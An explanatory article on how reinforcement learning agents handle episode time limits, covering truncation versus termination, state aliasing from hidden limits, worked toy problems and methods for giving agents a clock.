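# How reinforcement learning agents track elapsed time and the end of an episode

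## Episodes, time limits and three ways an agent can know the time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Agents usually practise in episodes. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a reset to a starting position until the run ends. In many standard practice environments, a step counter ends the episode if nothing else has. Designers often add the counter for their own convenience, but it changes the problem. The agent may not be able to foresee the end, but if it can, it may do better by acting differently in the last few steps than in the first few. Researchers have studied whether and how agents track the end of an episode in toy grid worlds, in simulated robots and, recently, in language models that work under a cap on the amount of text they may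 use.

### The hopper, its reward and its return

Hopper, a simulated robot in the widely used open-source library Gymnasium, illustrates most of the vocabulary. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library of practice environments, describes the robot on its *Hopper* page as a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, joined by three hinges. At every step the agent receives eleven numbers that describe the state, meaning the situation in which it has to act: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It then chooses an action, which consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 for the torques on the hinges. The simulation moves on by 0.008 seconds and returns a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 for each step on which the hopper stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques.

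The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the total reward from the present step onwards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that later work on the subject often cites, write the return in two forms. Without a time limit it is

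$$G_t = \sum_{j=t+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j-t-1} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the reward that arrives at step $j$ (so $R_{t+1}$ follows the action at step $t$), and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, scales reward down for each step of delay. With a limit of $T$ steps the sum stops early:

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t-1} R_j$$

A hopper that only stands still shows how much a time limit can change the value of a state. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, point out that it collects about 1 per step, or about 1,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no limit, standing still is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ at every step. With the limit, it is worth almost exactly 100 at the start, 63.4 with a hundred steps left, 9.6 with ten left and 1 with one left. The limit therefore hardly matters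 for most of the episode but matters a great deal near the end. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the sum would be infinite with no limit, but with the limit it starts at 1,000 and falls by 1 at each step. Pardo and colleagues note that people tend to keep $\gamma$ below 1 even when a limit makes this unnecessary, to give more weight to early reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) revives an old observation that one can read an endless discounted task as a task that stops at a random time. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but each step has a 1% chance of being the last. A reward $k$ steps ahead then counts only if the run survives the $k-1$ steps before it, which happens with probability $0.99^{k-1}$, the same weight as in the first formula. Such a run lasts 100 steps on average, but even after 500 steps the agent can still expect 100 more. A clock is therefore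 useless to the agent here, though it is useful under a time limit, where the end gets closer with each step.

Most algorithms use a value function $v(s)$, the agent's estimate of the return it will collect from state $s$ if it keeps to its current policy. They rarely wait for an episode to finish before updating this estimate. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves $v(s)$ towards $r + \gamma v(s')$. If the reward is 2, $v(s')$ is 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 51.5. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. It saves a great deal of time, but it also spreads errors from the last step of an episode to the steps before it.

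### How an episode ends, and why designers end it early

Gymnasium treats the hopper robot as fallen and stops the run if its torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. This is a termination, an end that belongs to the task and after which no reward can follow. If the hopper stays up, the run still stops after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. This is a truncation, an end that comes from outside the task when the hopper could have carried on.

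Whether a time limit counts as termination or truncation depends on what the designer wants, not on the physics of the simulation. If the goal is to travel as far as possible in eight seconds, the limit is part of the task, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts it as a termination. If the goal is a robot that hops indefinitely, the limit is not part of the task and counts as a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the best policy may well leave the car on course to crash just beyond the line, because the episode ends before the crash. If the line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it finishes more slowly and safely. The label also determines whether the algorithm should bootstrap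 from the final state, which is why Gymnasium reports termination and truncation separately.

A time limit can be useful even when the task does not need one. Towers and colleagues note that researchers have only so much time for their experiments, and without a limit, an episode in which a hopper never fell would never end. A limit also makes restarts more frequent, and Pardo and colleagues argue that frequent restarts from varied positions keep the agent from settling on a policy that suits only a fraction of the states it could be in.

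Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran four standard algorithms on simulated robots with no resets, and then again with a small chance of a reset at every step. On Swimmer, a robot that moves by undulating like a snake, the resets raised the final reward rate by 370%, 465% and 1,384% for three of the algorithms, but by only 9% for the fourth. The large improvements partly reflect how badly the agents did without resets. The researchers then plotted which states the agents had visited. A humanoid robot that was supposed to learn to stand up had spent long periods stuck in a small region of poor positions, which a reset would have got it out of. On Swimmer, one of the robot's angles drifted to about −50 radians within a million steps, so the network kept receiving values it had never seen. When the researchers wrapped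 the angles into a single turn, without changing the physics, the same three algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608% without any resets.

Farrahi and Mahmood found something similar with a two-jointed arm that has to reach for targets. In the usual version, the arm is reset to its starting position every 50 steps. Without those resets, most of their ten runs failed or learned far more slowly, and the arm often sat motionless or jammed against the limit of its base joint. They also stress that a reset and the end of an episode are separate events, though they tend to coincide. A designer can reset the body in the middle of an episode, or drop episodes and have the agent learn from one unbroken stream of experience, which is called a continuing task.

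This evidence supports resets more than a fixed count of steps. Wan and colleagues used random resets. A chance of 0.001 per step gives an average of 1,000 steps between resets, the same as Hopper's limit, but a clock could not help an agent predict the next one. A fixed count is easier to program and makes scores easy to compare, which is probably why it is still widely used.

### What the agent can observe

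The theory behind these algorithms assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state is enough to predict what comes next, without the history. Often the agent receives only an observation, a function of the state that may leave information out, and the problem is then partially observable. Towers and colleagues treat partial observability as the general case, and a Gymnasium environment corresponds roughly to a set of hidden states and a rule that turns each one into an observation.

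Leaving a quantity out of the observation does harm only if that quantity affects the future. By default, Hopper's eleven-number observation omits how far the robot has travelled. This does no harm on flat ground, because the same posture at the same speed leads to the same next posture wherever the robot is. The observation also omits the step count. If the time limit is only a training convenience, that too is harmless in principle, because the task itself has no last step. But if the limit is part of the task, the same posture has a very different future with 900 steps left than with 3. According to the Farama Foundation's guidance, the observation must then include some representation of the remaining time. Without it, the agent faces state aliasing, in which situations that call for different values look identical.

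Leaving forward distance out of Hopper's observations also removes a rough clock. Pardo and colleagues list distance among the clues from which an agent may infer the time without a clock, since a robot that runs at a steady pace covers ground in proportion to the steps it has taken. The Hopper documentation says distance is left out to encourage behaviour that does not depend on position.

### Elapsed time and remaining time

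Elapsed time, $t$, counts up from the reset, and remaining time, $T - t$, counts down to the limit. Remaining time is the one that matters for the return, because the second formula above has exactly $T - t$ terms. An agent can work out the remaining time from the elapsed time only if the limit is fixed and known. Nobody has to give the agent the limit, because if every training run stops at step 1,000, learning can build that limit into the policy. Pardo and colleagues say that elapsed time would be enough where the limit never varies, though they gave their own agents the remaining time for generality.

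Suppose instead that half the episodes stop after 200 steps and half after 1,000. At step 150, an agent that knows only the elapsed time could have 50 or 850 steps left, so the best it can do is hedge. Past step 200, it can tell that the episode will last 1,000 steps. A limit that changes after training is a worse problem, because an agent that learned with an elapsed-time counter and a limit of 1,000 would act at step 490 as if it had 510 steps left, even if the new limit were 500.

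Ready-made code exists for both kinds of clock. The Farama Foundation provides a wrapper, software around an environment, that appends the elapsed step count to the observation. SB3-Contrib, an add-on to a popular training library, includes among its *Gym Wrappers* one that appends the remaining time on a normalised scale. Its test mode holds the added number at zero so a researcher can check whether the agent has merely memorised a sequence of actions tied to the clock.

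### Three routes to the time

The simplest way is to give the agent the time as an input. For the hopper, this adds a twelfth number to the other eleven. Pardo and colleagues call an agent time-aware if its input includes the remaining time and time-unaware if it doesn't. Formally, the designer replaces each state $s$ with a pair $(t, s)$. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an equivalent method that leaves the state unchanged and keeps a separate value function and policy for every step, $V_t(s)$ and $\pi_t$. Either way, a table of values grows in proportion to the number of steps, while a neural network needs only one extra input.

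An agent without a clock may keep track of time in its memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues trained agents to observe the gap between two flashes on a screen and then wait equally long before moving their gaze to a target. One of the agents had a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity from each step to the next. That activity rose steadily between the flashes and fell back during the wait, like a counter running up and then down.

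The third way is to infer the time from the agent's body or surroundings. In the same experiment, an agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It moved its gaze along much the same path each time, so where it was looking indicated how much time had passed. A hopper that could observe its distance from the start could estimate the time in a similar way.

An agent can use memory or movement to measure the time elapsed since a reset, a flash or some other event, but neither can provide the time limit $T$. If the limit varies from run to run, the agent needs an input that gives the remaining time or something in its surroundings that visibly runs down, such as a battery.

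### What "aware" means

Here, an agent is aware of the time left if its values or actions depend on how much of the episode remains. This can be tested on a hopper by keeping its posture and speed the same, changing only the number of steps left, and checking whether its value estimate or its torques change. A hopper whose estimate falls from about 100 to 1 during an episode passes, even if its gait never changes. So does one that throws itself forward in the last few steps to gain distance, as Pardo and colleagues' hopper did once it had a clock. A hopper that hops well still fails if its estimate and gait stay constant.

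This definition is broader than "time-aware" because it includes agents that have no clock in their input but can tell how much time is left from memory or from some clue in what they observe. It is also narrower, because it excludes agents that have a clock but have learned to ignore it. The agent does not have to represent the remaining time as such. When the limit never varies, relying on elapsed time or distance covered is equivalent in practice to relying on remaining time, but this stops being true once the limit changes.

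An agent could be excellent at timing events within an episode without knowing when the episode will end. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) presents cooking tasks in which an agent must wait for soup in an oven with an invisible timer. Recurrent agents with enough memory learned to do this, while a memoryless network showed only limited ability. But timing the soup does not require the agent to track the episode's 200-step limit.

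"Aware" here describes only what an agent's values and actions vary with, and assumes nothing about subjective experience. Pednekar and colleagues compared their agents with human timing data and found curves of a human-like shape in one task, but no quantitative evidence of human-like timing. They caution that agents that solve such tasks do not necessarily process or perceive time as people do.

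## Why a hidden time limit breaks the Markov property

The hopper's observations do not show how many steps are left, which matters if the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues based a formal argument on this missing information. They also devised two toy problems, one in which no agent without a clock can follow the best policy, and another in which such an agent could follow it but does not learn it.

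### A stack of copies

Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a time limit as a stack of $T$ copies of the environment, one for each step from 0 to $T-1$, all containing the same postures. An action taken in copy $t$ moves the agent to a posture in copy $t+1$, and any action taken in the last copy leads to a terminal state with no further reward. The full state is therefore the posture together with the copy number. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same construction, written as an expanded state space $\tilde{S} = S \times \{1, \ldots, H\}$, where the horizon $H$ is the fixed length of the episode.

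The Markov property holds in the expanded space because posture and time together determine the probability of everything that can happen next. An agent without a clock receives only the posture, so $T$ different states look identical to it. This is called state aliasing, and it turns a fully observable problem into a partially observable one.

We can check the Markov property by asking whether knowing the history would improve a prediction. If a hopper robot stands perfectly still for a 1,000-step episode, its posture is the same at every step. Given only that posture, the chance that the next step is the last is 1 in 1,000. Given the posture and that 999 steps have passed, the chance is 1. The Markov property requires these two probabilities to be equal.

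### The apparent risk of an ending depends on the policy

To an agent without a clock, the time limit looks like a random event that can strike in any state. The apparent risk in state $s$ is the number of times the limit cuts the agent off there, divided by the number of steps it spends there:

$$P(\text{cut-off} \mid s) = \frac{P(S_{T-1} = s)}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(S_t = s)}$$

The agent's policy determines both the numerator and denominator of this fraction. Pardo and colleagues give the two extremes. An agent that never leaves its starting state spends $T$ steps there and is cut off once, so the apparent risk is $1/T$. An agent that leaves at once and never comes back has an apparent risk of zero. Most policies fall in between. With a limit of 10 steps, an agent that leaves for good with probability 0.1 at each step faces an apparent risk of about 6% per step in the starting state, compared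 with 10% if it never leaves. If it leaves with probability 0.5, the risk drops to about 0.1%.

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a stationary environment, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define in *Reinforcement Learning* as one whose transition and reward probabilities do not change over time. When the time limit is hidden, these probabilities appear to change whenever the agent's policy changes, as it does during learning. Records of earlier steps also go out of date, because they reflect how often the limit ended the episode under an older policy.

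### Two targets for one posture

The hidden limit also disturbs the updates themselves. In one-step bootstrapping, the target for an agent that knows the time is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s', T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent without a clock has to drop the second argument and use $v(s')$. The target for the same posture is then $r$ on the last step and $r + \gamma v(s')$ on every other step, so the estimate settles somewhere between them.

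The motionless hopper earns a reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The target for its value estimate $v$ is $1 + 0.99v$ on the first 999 steps of a 1,000-step episode and 1 on the last. The estimate stops moving when $v = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.999\,v$, which gives $v \approx 91$. That is about 9 below the true value for most of the episode and 90 above it on the last step.

Without discounting, the error is much larger. The balance becomes $v = 1 + 0.999v$, so $v = 1{,}000$ at every step. This is correct only at the first step and is about twice the true average over the episode. In effect, the agent has learned the value of a run that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping at each step.

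A wrong value estimate does not always lead to a wrong action. If the estimate were 9 too low in every state, the ranking of the actions would stay the same. The agent can choose a wrong action when the best action depends on the time, or when the error differs between states.

### The Last Moment problem

The Last Moment problem is one of the smallest tasks in which the best action depends on the time. The agent starts in state A, where it can either stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of −1 at every step there. The episode ends after $T$ steps. If the agent jumps with $k$ steps left, counting the jump itself, it gets 1 and then −1 on each of the remaining $k-1$ steps, for a total of $2-k$. Jumping on the last step therefore gives a total of 1.

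An agent that observes the time stays for $T-1$ steps and then jumps, scoring 1 whatever the limit. An agent with no access to the time or its own history must follow the same rule every time it is in A, so it can only jump with some fixed probability $p$.

With $T = 2$, jumping at once scores 0, since the agent gains 1 and then loses 1. Staying once and then jumping scores 1, and staying twice scores 0. An agent that can't see the time must jump with the same probability $p$ at each step, so its expected score is $p(1-p)$. The highest expected score is 0.25, at $p = 0.5$, which is better than always staying. The text Pardo and colleagues published in 2018 gives staying in place as the best feasible policy for any $T$ above 1. A later revision of their paper corrects this and gives the 50% jump as the best policy for $T = 2$.

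From $T = 3$ onwards, staying is best. Write $J_T$ for the expected score with limit $T$. The agent either jumps on the first step, for a score of $2 - T$, or stays and then faces the same game with one step fewer:

$$J_T = p\,(2-T) + (1-p)\,J_{T-1}$$

For $T = 3$ this gives $J_3 = -p + p(1-p)^2 = -p^2(2-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ above zero. For longer limits both terms are negative, so any chance of jumping lowers the score. With $T = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, the agent's average score is $-0.375$.

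More training cannot close the gap between 0 and 1, because an agent that knows only that it is in A cannot distinguish the last step from the others. It would need a clock or enough memory to count steps.

### Working backwards from the limit

When the rules of the environment are known, the standard way to find the best policy under a time limit is backward induction. Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, states it as a theorem and credits the technique to the mathematician Richard Bellman. The method starts from the end, where no reward remains, and steps back one decision at a time. With $k$ steps left, the best achievable value of a state is

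$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In the Last Moment problem, without discounting, the calculation takes only a few lines:

- With one step left in A, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so the agent should jump. State A is worth 1 and state B is worth −1.
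- With two steps left, jumping is worth $1 - 1 = 0$ and staying is worth $0 + 1 = 1$, so the agent should stay.
- With three steps left, jumping is worth $1 - 2 = -1$ and staying is still worth 1. The gap widens with every further step back.

The optimal policy for a task with a fixed time limit is a list of rules for choosing actions, one for each step. Kallenberg attributes the change in rules from step to step to the finite horizon. If the task never ends and rewards are discounted, there is always an optimal policy that uses the same rule at every step.

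Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the agent takes the best action for $h$ remaining steps, then the best for $h-1$, and so on down to 1. They contrast it with receding-horizon control, where the agent always acts as though $h$ steps were left. In the Last Moment problem, with $h = 10$, such an agent would stay in A forever.

The effect can appear even when the environment has only one state. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a gambler with a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines whose odds are unknown. The more pulls are left, the more useful it is to try unfamiliar machines, since the gambler has more chances to use what they learn. On the last pull, exploring has no benefit, so the gambler should play the machine that looks best.

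### Values that leak across a gridworld

In the second toy problem, the agent could follow the best policy without a clock. The environment is a small grid with a goal worth 50 in the top-right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom-left. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps or on reaching a goal. The best policy is to head for a goal if one is close enough and otherwise to stay put. A fixed rule for each cell is enough because an agent that sets out from three moves away always has exactly the steps it needs.

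Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this grid with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each cell and updates it using the estimate for the best action in the next cell. The agents acted at random while they learned, and the discount factor was $\gamma = 0.99$. One agent had a separate table of estimates for each time step and learned the best policy. The other had a single table and learned to walk towards the closest goal even when it could not get there in time.

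The error begins two moves from a goal. In a cell next to the larger goal, the target for moving in is always $50 - 1 = 49$, since the episode ends there whatever the time. In cells further away, the agent may have three, two or one steps left. According to Pardo and colleagues, it therefore bootstraps from the next cell two-thirds of the time and gets only the penalty of −1 in the other third:

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\Big(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\Big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66 \max_{s'} v(s')$$

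The two-thirds figure is approximate because episodes that reach a goal stop early, so nearby cells get slightly fewer late visits. The formula gives 31.3 at two moves from the larger goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four.

The table compares these figures with the best achievable values, computed by backward induction. The last row gives the average total reward of an agent that always heads for the goal and is equally likely to have three, two or one steps left. None of the figures include the smaller goal.

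| Moves to the larger goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value, 3 steps left | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Best value, 2 steps left | 49 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Best value, 1 step left | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned by bootstrapping without a clock | 49 | 31.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Average total reward when heading for the goal | 49 | 31.3 | 14.3 | −2.0 |

A cell four moves from the goal has a true value of zero at every point in the episode, yet its learned value is 12. An agent that steps from there to the next cell has at most two steps left but is still three moves from the goal. Its update nevertheless bootstraps from the next cell's learned value of 19.7, which is that high because other episodes began there with all three steps available. The table stores one value per cell, so it cannot separate the two situations. Staying put for a step has a learned value of only $0.66 \times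 12.0 = 7.9$, so the agent sets out, incurs the penalty for three moves and is one cell short of the goal when the episode ends. On a large enough grid, the formula would give positive values as far as seven moves away.

Pardo and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods, which wait until the end of an episode and learn from the rewards it produced, avoid this leakage. The last row of the table shows why, since over complete episodes, setting out from four moves away loses 2 on average, while staying loses nothing. These methods would still fail on the Last Moment problem, because there the agent lacks the information it needs, however it updates its estimates.

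### Harada and the older literature

Pardo and colleagues say that work on dynamic programming and optimal control had long established the importance of time in finite-horizon problems, but that reinforcement learning researchers and the designers of popular benchmarks had largely overlooked it. They credit Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) with first demonstrating its importance within reinforcement learning.

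Harada's main concern was efficiency. A designer can convert a finite-horizon problem into an endless one by adding time to the state, and then apply any standard algorithm. Harada showed that this wastes what the designer already knows about the environment. In a grid, a step to the right leads to the same cell whether the agent takes it early or late, so one observed move applies at every time step. A standard algorithm given both cell and time has to learn the move separately for each time step. Harada's algorithm, $Q_T$-learning, updates many time steps at once. Pardo and colleagues did not adopt this approach because they wanted to cover tasks in which the rewards and the effects of actions can also change with time.

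Other researchers have included time in the state for reasons unrelated to an episode's end. Boyan and Littman's *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs* (2000) added a continuous time dimension for tasks such as planning a route by public transport, where the hour affects whether a stop is a good place to wait. *About Time* (2025) added clock readings to the state so that agents can learn from rewards that depend on delays and deadlines.

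Much of the theory of episodic learning has always included the step number. *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021) proves convergence for a version of Q-learning that keeps separate estimates for each step, and *ReversedQ* (2026) indexes the policy, rewards, transitions and values by step. Practical benchmarks have tended to omit the step number. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of training choices, points out that its environments have step limits but leave the number of remaining steps out of the observation, which makes them non-Markovian and potentially harder to learn.

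### When the flaw does little harm

Many agents have nonetheless learned those benchmarks well without a clock. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons.

A hidden time limit may do little harm if it is so long that episodes hardly ever reach it. Pardo and colleagues give the example of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games with a five-minute limit. But agents can start reaching the limit more often as they learn. A hopper that falls after 60 steps never reaches its limit of 1,000, whereas one that has learned to stay upright reaches it in every episode. Pardo and colleagues observed that on some simulated robots, the limit cut episodes off more often as the agents improved, which made the returns inconsistent.

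Aliasing also does little harm if the agent rarely gets the same observation at different times. The Last Moment problem is the worst case, because the agent observes state A at every possible time. If the gridworld agent instead started every episode in the same cell and walked straight to a goal, it would always reach a given cell with the same number of steps left, so it could infer the remaining time from its position.

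*Bad Habits* (2023) analyses the reverse case, in which the time step stands in for location, using an agent that observes both in a grid. When the agent moves at random, only its location predicts whether it is about to collect the reward. When it always starts in the same cell and follows one fixed route, the time step predicts the reward just as well, and the best policy can ignore location. By the same reasoning, location can stand in for time, but only while the agent keeps to its route. During training, the agent tries random actions and its policy keeps changing, so location indicates the time less reliably than it does under a finished policy.

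The discount factor often has the largest effect on how much a time limit changes a state's value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by 0.37, and one 500 steps away by 0.007. If the reward is constant, these weights are also the share of the no-limit value that the limit removes when 100 or 500 steps remain. A limit of 1,000 steps therefore hardly matters until late in the episode, while a limit of 50 steps removes about 61% of the value at the first step.

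*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to set how far past the nominal limit a practice episode should run. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, rewards more than $k$ steps ahead can add at most $r_{\max}\,\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. For rewards of at most 1 per step, this bound falls below 1 after 22 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, after 459 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and after 6,905 steps with $\gamma = 0.999$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a limit of 1,000 steps can affect values throughout the episode.

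The drawback of a small discount factor is that it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three routes in which an agent with $\gamma = 0.2$ prefers a small early reward, although another route gives more reward over 1,000 steps. The effect is starker in the Last Moment problem. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the later penalties in the trap add up to a discounted total of at most about 0.67, so jumping at once is the best policy whether or not the agent has a clock, and aliasing no longer harms the discounted return. Without discounting, that policy scores −98 over an episode of 100 steps, while waiting for the last moment would have scored 1.

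## Giving the agent a clock, and what it then does near the end

The simplest way to fix the aliasing is to show the agent how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time $T-t$, scaled to between −1 and 1, to the observation and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. If −1 marks the end of the episode, a hopper with 250 of its 1,000 steps left receives −0.5. Without scaling, the count would start at 1,000, much larger than the joint angles, and networks tend to learn poorly from inputs of such different sizes.

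The clock's scale matters if the time limit later changes. Suppose a designer trains the hopper with a limit of 1,000 steps and then runs it for 500. If the clock is still scaled to 1,000 steps, it starts at 0, and the hopper acts as it learned to act halfway through an episode. If the clock is rescaled to 500 steps, it starts at 1, but each step moves it twice as far, so with ten steps left the hopper acts as if it had twenty.

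### Nineteen control tasks

Pardo and colleagues tested the clock with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. They ran PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, including Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, except on Reacher, a robot arm task with a limit of 50. Both versions used the same ten random seeds on each task and were run with discount factors of 0.99 and 1. Both also treated the time limit as a real ending, so the clock was the only difference.

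With $\gamma = 0.99$, agents with and without a clock often learned at the same pace at first. The agent without a clock then levelled off on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, once it was good enough to reach the time limit regularly. With $\gamma = 1$, training without a clock often diverged drastically, and the clock made a much bigger difference.

The value estimates help explain this. On InvertedPendulum, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step. The true value of a balanced pole falls as time runs out, along an exponential curve if $\gamma = 0.99$ and a straight line if $\gamma = 1$. The agent with a clock quickly learned the right curve in both cases, while the agent without one slowly learned a flat average, which can be right at only one moment in the episode.

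A flat estimate also distorts the policy, because PPO updates the policy by comparing the reward that followed each action with the reward the value function predicted. Suppose the estimate is 500 at every step and $\gamma = 1$. On the last step the agent receives a reward of 1, which is 499 less than predicted. PPO spreads part of this shortfall over the preceding actions and makes them less likely, although no action could have prevented the episode from ending.

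The results come from one algorithm with its published settings, and the clock gave a clear advantage on several of the tasks but not all. It helped most with $\gamma = 1$, which few people use in practice, so the plateaus at $\gamma = 0.99$ are more relevant to ordinary training.

### One value function for each horizon

Instead of feeding the time into one value function, an algorithm can learn many value functions, one for each number of steps ahead. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach. Their $V^h(s)$ estimates the reward the agent will collect over the next $h$ steps from state $s$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm updates every horizon from the one below it:

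$$V^h(s) \leftarrow V^h(s) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma V^{h-1}(s') - V^h(s)\,\big], \qquad V^0(s) = 0$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a motionless hopper with $\gamma = 0.99$, $V^1$ settles at 1, $V^2$ at 1.99 and $V^3$ at about 2.97.

De Asis and colleagues mainly wanted to make learning stable. In ordinary bootstrapping, a value function learns from its own estimates, so errors can feed back and grow. In their method, an error in $V^5$ can affect $V^6$ and above but can never return to $V^5$. They proved that the method converges under certain assumptions, and they report that it can compete with standard methods such as Q-learning.

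The method also uses experience efficiently, because each observed step updates the estimates for every horizon, much as in Harada's $Q_T$-learning. With PPO and a clock, a step taken with 40 steps left gives direct evidence only about having 40 steps left, and the network has to generalise to other remaining times. Separate horizons also show when the agent expects a reward, because $V^{40} - V^{39}$ is the discounted reward it expects on the fortieth step from now.

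The drawback is that a horizon of 900 steps needs 900 updates for every step the agent takes, though the updates can run in parallel. If the aim is only to predict the rewards of a fixed policy, the algorithm can add up 30 real rewards at a time and keep only every thirtieth value function, which cuts the work to 59 operations per step. An agent that is also improving its policy generally can't do this, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next and the agent needs the estimates in between.

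An agent with these value functions still needs a clock to choose among them. With 12 steps left in a time-limited task, it should pick the action with the highest estimated value over 12 steps. If it always used the 100-step estimate, it would never change its behaviour near the end.

### Commands with a deadline

Upside-down reinforcement learning includes the clock in a command to the agent. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the policy receives the state and a command that specifies a desired return and a desired horizon, such as "collect 300 within 100 steps". If the agent earns 4 on the first step, the command becomes "collect 296 within 99 steps".

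The agent learns from its own past episodes how to follow commands. The pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) picks a random moment in each stored episode and calculates how much reward followed and how many steps remained. It then trains the policy to reproduce the action taken at that moment, given the state and those two numbers. If a hopper collected a reward of 240 in its last 80 steps, the episode becomes an example of how to collect 240 in 80 steps, even if the hopper was not aiming for that.

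The requested horizon can differ from the time limit. A user could ask the hopper for 300 steps of running in an episode that lasts 1,000. In both versions of the algorithm the countdown stops at 1, so after step 300 the hopper would receive the input for a final step on every remaining step. If it had learned to do something special on the last step, it would keep trying to do that.

Learning from past outcomes is also risky in a random environment, because a lucky result can make a poor action look like the right way to carry out a command. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) examines this problem formally, treating the state, remaining horizon and goal as one extended state.

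Decision Transformer, a related method from 2021, also conditions the policy on a desired return, but it gives the network the current step number instead of a countdown. As with any elapsed-time clock, this determines how much time is left only if the episode limit stays the same.

### The hopper's last steps

A clock affects both how well an agent learns and what it does near the end of an episode. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper with a 300-step limit. The agent with a clock consistently learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which they compare to a photo finish. The agent without a clock never learned to do this. With $\gamma = 1$, its training became highly unstable, and it sometimes settled on standing still to collect the reward for staying upright.

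The leap can increase the hopper's total reward because a fall loses only the rewards it would have collected afterwards. Suppose the hopper gets a reward of 4 per step while running, and a leap adds 1 per step for 20 steps and ends in a fall. With 100 steps left, the leap gains 20 and loses 80 steps of running, worth 320. With 20 steps left, it gains 20 and loses nothing. The leap breaks even with 25 steps left, so the hopper needs to know the time to within a few steps.

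### The queue of cars

Pardo and colleagues also designed a problem in which the agent should take more risks as time runs out. The agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but crashes with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

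The best choices follow from backward induction. Let $V_k(d)$ be the highest achievable chance of reaching the exit from $d$ slots away with $k$ steps left, with no discounting:

$$V_k(d) = \max\big\{\,0.5\,V_{k-1}(d-1) + 0.5\,V_{k-1}(d),\;\; 0.8\,V_{k-1}(d-1) + 0.1\,V_{k-1}(d)\,\big\}$$

The first option is to stay in the queue and the second is to overtake. Overtaking is better when $V_{k-1}(d)$ is less than three-quarters of $V_{k-1}(d-1)$, that is, when one slot makes a big difference to the agent's chances.

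An agent one slot from the exit with one step left should overtake, which gives it an 80% chance of getting out instead of 50%. With two steps left it should wait, because waiting once and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. It should overtake from two slots away when three or fewer steps are left, and from three slots away when four or fewer are left. If it had only nine steps to cover all nine slots, overtaking every time would succeed about 13% of the time, and waiting every time about 0.2%.

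PPO with a clock learned to choose moves based on both the distance and the time left. Without a clock, the agent could learn only a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and it settled on different suboptimal mixtures depending on the random seed.

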